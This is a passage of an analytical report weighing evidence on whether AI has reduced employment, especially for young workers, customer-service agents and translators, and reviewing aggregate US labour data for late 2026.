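Unemployment rates by occupation also leave out people who never entered the occupation, because surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation they last held. A hiring freeze could therefore keep graduates out of software for a long time without raising unemployment among software developers. This weakens McCrory's finding that unemployment has not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, which Lichtenberg treats as evidence against Amodei.

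### Firms that adopted AI

All of these American studies infer AI's effect from how exposed an occupation is. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) instead surveyed workers about their use of chatbots. Working with Statistics Denmark in late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, software development and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT's release.

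"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects," a study of Danish workers, found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Denmark has had the same decline as the United States in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, but the decline was no larger at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. Chatbots did change the work people did. 85 percent of users said they spent the time saved on other tasks, and about 17 percent of users at firms promoting chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

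This is strong evidence against a large early effect, since Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones. But the records stop in December 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. About 40 percent of workers in the comparison group had used chatbots, even though their employers did nothing to promote them. A firm that stops hiring because it expects AI to improve would also count as a non-adopter.

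Meng and Chen cite another study in which American firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors, but also one in which firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

In an October 2025 report, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found that the overall mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after computers and the internet arrived, and that part of the shift was under way before ChatGPT. That fits the payroll data, which show that total employment in exposed occupations has grown. But the researchers' measure covers workers of all ages, so it would barely show a change confined to people in their early twenties.

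| Study | Data up to | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Exposed and less exposed jobs, by age | Ages 22–25 down 19% relative to peers |
| Meng and Chen | End of 2025 (employer records) | Same, with earlier recessions | Similar gap, but also after 2001 and 2008 |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Graduates and other groups | No rise in unemployment |
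| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Chatbot users and non-users | No effect above 2% |

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Layoffs remain the least settled point. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the group's work as suggestive evidence that college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI are losing work at a higher rate.

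### Customer service

Customer support is one of the occupations in which young workers' employment has fallen. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports one of the first large workplace trials of generative AI, which covered about 5,000 support agents at a software company. Agents given a tool that suggested replies during chats resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Beginners gained most and the most experienced agents gained very little, apparently because the tool passed on what the best agents did.

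If customers ask for help as often as before, a 15 percent productivity gain means the company needs about 13 percent fewer agents (1/1.15 = 0.87). Higher demand is unlikely to offset much of that, because people don't buy support for its own sake and a company that saves money on it has little reason to want more calls. Customers may get in touch more often when help is quicker, but no study here measures by how much.

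Employment of young customer service agents has fallen, even though software that advises agents helps beginners most and so should make them more attractive to hire. The most likely reason is that companies moved from software that advises agents to software that answers customers directly. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells this kind of software, said that AI had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

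Some companies reversed these decisions. Klarna's chief executive said in May 2025 that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had decided to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, reversed that decision in August 2025 and admitted that it hadn't properly considered how much work remained. People still handle the difficult calls, as they did at the company Wu visited in Hangzhou. But rehiring some agents doesn't restore earlier staffing levels, and these companies made the news because their decisions were dramatic, so they may not be typical.

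In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on support specialists' earnings or hours up to the end of 2024. This is consistent with the trial gains and the company announcements if displacement began only when companies handed whole conversations to AI, which was still rare in 2024. The total number of agents who have lost work is unclear, partly because support work also moves between countries.

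### Translators

Free machine translation has been available on the web since 1997, so translators were competing with software long before ChatGPT. The number of American interpreters and translators still grew by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018, more than twice as fast as the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected.

Some of that growth was in work the software didn't do. BLS counts interpreters, who work with speech in courts and hospitals, together with translators, who work with text. Early machine translation was also too unreliable for contracts or medical leaflets, and international business produced more text to translate.

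An occupation can grow and still have fewer jobs than it would have had without automation. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions by how much people used Google Translate. Where use rose by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew about 0.7 points more slowly. They estimate that this led to about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs nationwide between 2010 and 2023, equal to more than a third of the occupation. However, regions that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways that affect translator jobs.

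The number of interpreters and translators grew by half in the decade to 2018, then stopped growing. BLS counted about 76,000 in 2018 and about 75,000 in 2024. The occupation has plainly changed, although the pandemic fell in the middle of those six years and interpreters lost work when courts closed.

The number of translators is also a poor guide to how they are doing, since many are freelancers paid by the word. More and more of their work is post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft for a lower rate. Suppose a translator used to do 10,000 words a week at 10 cents each, and now edits twice as fast at 6 cents. (The figures are invented.)

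| | Words per week | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Post-editing, with enough work to fill the week | 20,000 | $1,200 |
| Post-editing, with the same amount of work as before | 10,000 | $600 |

Income rises only if clients send much more text. The official count is the same in all three rows, so pay can fall without the count showing it, as happened with hand-loom weavers before 1820.

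There is some evidence that translators' incomes are falling. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, 36 percent of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that writers and editors on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, took on about 2 percent fewer jobs after ChatGPT appeared and earned about 5 percent less a month. These effects are small, and they date from ChatGPT's first months, when its model was much weaker than current ones.

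### The American economy in late 2026

The wider labour market shows no sign of mass displacement. Smith noted in September that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in work was close to its highest ever. But in November employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell only because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year.

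Economists interpreted the report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because employment can't grow when there is hardly anyone left to hire. A hiring freeze could also produce the same report if discouraged people stopped looking for work. Near-record prime-age employment supports Weinberg's interpretation, but that figure excludes everyone under 25.

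Young workers' losses are too small to change these totals much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent shortfall, the loss would be little more than 1 percent of jobs in the sample. Low unemployment is therefore good evidence that Amodei's forecast is not coming true early, but it does little to show that AI hasn't harmed young people.

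Productivity growth doesn't suggest mass replacement either. If firms were producing as much with far fewer people, output per hour would jump. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, which is at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years.

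The most worrying aggregate figure is workers' share of what the economy produces. The International Business Times reported in December 2026, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. It is falling now because wages rose by 3 percent over the past year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, according to Rainey's figures.

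AI could be contributing to the declines in workers' share of income and real pay, by weakening their bargaining position or sending more income to the firms that sell chips and models. But that share had been falling since the early 2000s, and inflation alone would have cut real pay this year. None of the studies here separates AI's effect from the other causes.

On this evidence, AI most plausibly explains part of the drop in hiring of young people for office work that software can do outright. The payroll estimates put the whole gap at 9 to 18 points, depending on whether education counts as a rival explanation, and similar gaps opened after earlier recessions without AI. Technology is a more likely cause of the slower growth in translators' employment, but that involves only tens of thousands of people. AI is also adding jobs. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers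 add 13,000 workers in November, when total employment fell.
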